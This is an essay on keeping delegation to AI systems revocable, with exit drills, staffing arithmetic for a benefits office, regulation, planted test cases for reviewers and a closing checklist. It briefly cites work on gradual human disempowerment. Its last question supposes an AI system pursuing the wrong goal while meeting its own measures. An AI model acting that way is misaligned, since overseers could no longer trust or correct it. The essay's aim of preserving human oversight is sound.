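People can formally keep the power to set goals but stop exercising it. If an AI system always presents a ranked list of goals, a committee may get used to choosing the top one. Yao warns that people may then forget that somebody could have asked a different question. A parliament could guard against this by debating its priorities before it sees the system's draft budget, just as a radiologist can write down her opinion before she sees the AI's.

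### Exit drills

An office may be unable to work without its AI system even if it has skilled staff, a short list of decisions reserved for people, and a contract it can cancel. The easiest way to find out is to switch the system off for a while.

The WannaCry computer virus showed what can happen when people haven't rehearsed for a computer failure. In May 2017 it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England, and they cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The National Audit Office found that the health department had a plan for such an attack but had never tested it locally. At first it was unclear who should lead the response, and medical skill could not settle that.

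The number of staff can matter as much as their skill. The benefits office handles about 200 claims a week, and reviewing the system's recommendations at six minutes each takes 20 hours. If officials needed 45 minutes to decide each claim themselves, the same claims would take 150 hours. Two officials working 35 hours a week each could decide only 93 of them. The other 107 would wait, and after ten weeks the backlog would be more than 1,000. If the office had kept only those two officials, it could not go back to deciding all its claims without hiring, even if both were excellent.

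A one-afternoon drill would miss this, since staff can stay late or leave work for the next day. Drills should last long enough for a backlog to form, perhaps two weeks, and some should come without warning. The office could protect claimants by bringing in extra staff if the queue passed a fixed limit, and by handling urgent claims as usual. How often it needed the extra staff would be one of the drill's findings.

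The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to have tested plans for leaving any technology supplier on which an important function depends. But a bank can meet this requirement by moving to another supplier. It might replace one AI system with another every year and never find out whether its own staff could assess a loan.

Claimants also need to be able to choose a human decision. Yao argues that nobody can really refuse an automated service if refusal brings delay, suspicion or worse treatment. A claimant who has to wait four months for a human decision has little choice. If almost nobody asks for a human decision, the office will soon have no reason to keep staff who can make one.

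### Competition

A company that keeps its people in practice pays for it now, while much of the benefit goes to others. If its profit would otherwise be 3 per cent of revenue, spending 1 per cent of revenue on practice takes a third of that profit. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to cut such spending even before AI can do the work.

A rule that binds everyone removes most of this disadvantage. All American airlines must follow the 90-day rule, so none of them loses business by obeying it. The FAA's advice on flying by hand doesn't have this effect, because an airline can save training time by ignoring it. STOC could act alone because researchers value its prestige enough to make a video, but few employers have that much influence over their customers.

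Governments can also make companies share the cost of training. Britain introduced a levy in 2017 that large employers could recover by paying for apprenticeships. In the following year the number of people starting apprenticeships fell by about a quarter, and critics complained that companies were using the money for management courses for existing staff. A levy to preserve human judgement would need to fund only training in which newcomers make real decisions under supervision, since employers will otherwise choose cheaper training that qualifies.

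A government could start with public services, which have fewer competitors. It would still have to defend the expense every year to voters who see no immediate result. Nobody can impose a rule on all countries, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

Rivalry between countries, however, sometimes encourages them to keep people in practice. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. A country that fears an attack on its AI systems has a similar reason to keep some people able to work without them. It has less reason to preserve human judgement in places no enemy would attack, such as a benefits office.

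### When practice becomes an empty exercise

People can practise without paying attention when nothing depends on the result, and reserving real cases for them remedies that. But their attention can also lapse when the stakes are real, especially if they rarely find anything wrong. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. An official checking a system that gets 2 per cent of claims wrong is much closer to the second situation.

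Airport security services deal with this by using software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The screener learns at once whether she spotted the image, and her managers can see how alert she is. The benefits office could add made-up claims to its queue, each with a wrong recommendation. Adding 16 of these to each week's 200 real claims would show an official about 20 wrong recommendations instead of four, without affecting any claimant.

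The made-up files must contain something that a careful reader could notice, such as a medical letter that contradicts the form. An official who learns to spot these errors is no better at finding ones that leave no trace in the file. The office also has to count the correct recommendations she rejects, because if managers reward her only for finding planted errors, she will start rejecting too many.

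Compulsory practice can burden people without teaching them anything. Yao distinguishes friction that helps people form judgement, such as comparing alternatives before a serious decision, from needless paperwork and confusing appeals, which mainly exclude people with little time or money. A rule that makes an official explain a refusal may keep her in practice, unlike one that makes the claimant fill in the form twice.

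Senior staff may also keep the interesting reserved cases, leaving novices to approve recommendations and miss the practice they need. Yao therefore suggests checking who becomes more capable through a system and who only receives its output. The benefits office could give every second reserved claim to a newcomer working beside an experienced official, so that the people who will have to teach later get practice.

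### Questions for judging whether a delegation is revocable

An organisation should be able to answer these questions with names and dates. If it cannot, people may have the right to take the decision back from the AI but no practical way to do so.

1. Who could do the work without the AI system, and when did each of them last decide a real case?
2. How long would it take to assemble enough of these people, and can those who depend on the service wait that long?
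3. Who is learning the work now, and from whom?
4. When did the service last run without the system, for how long, and how large was the backlog?
5. Who may end the delegation, and can they do it without stopping the service, losing its records or handing the work to another AI system?
6. Which other organisations rely on the same people as their fallback, and would there be enough of them if all needed help at once?
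7. Who would notice that the system was pursuing the wrong goal, even if it made no errors by its own measure?
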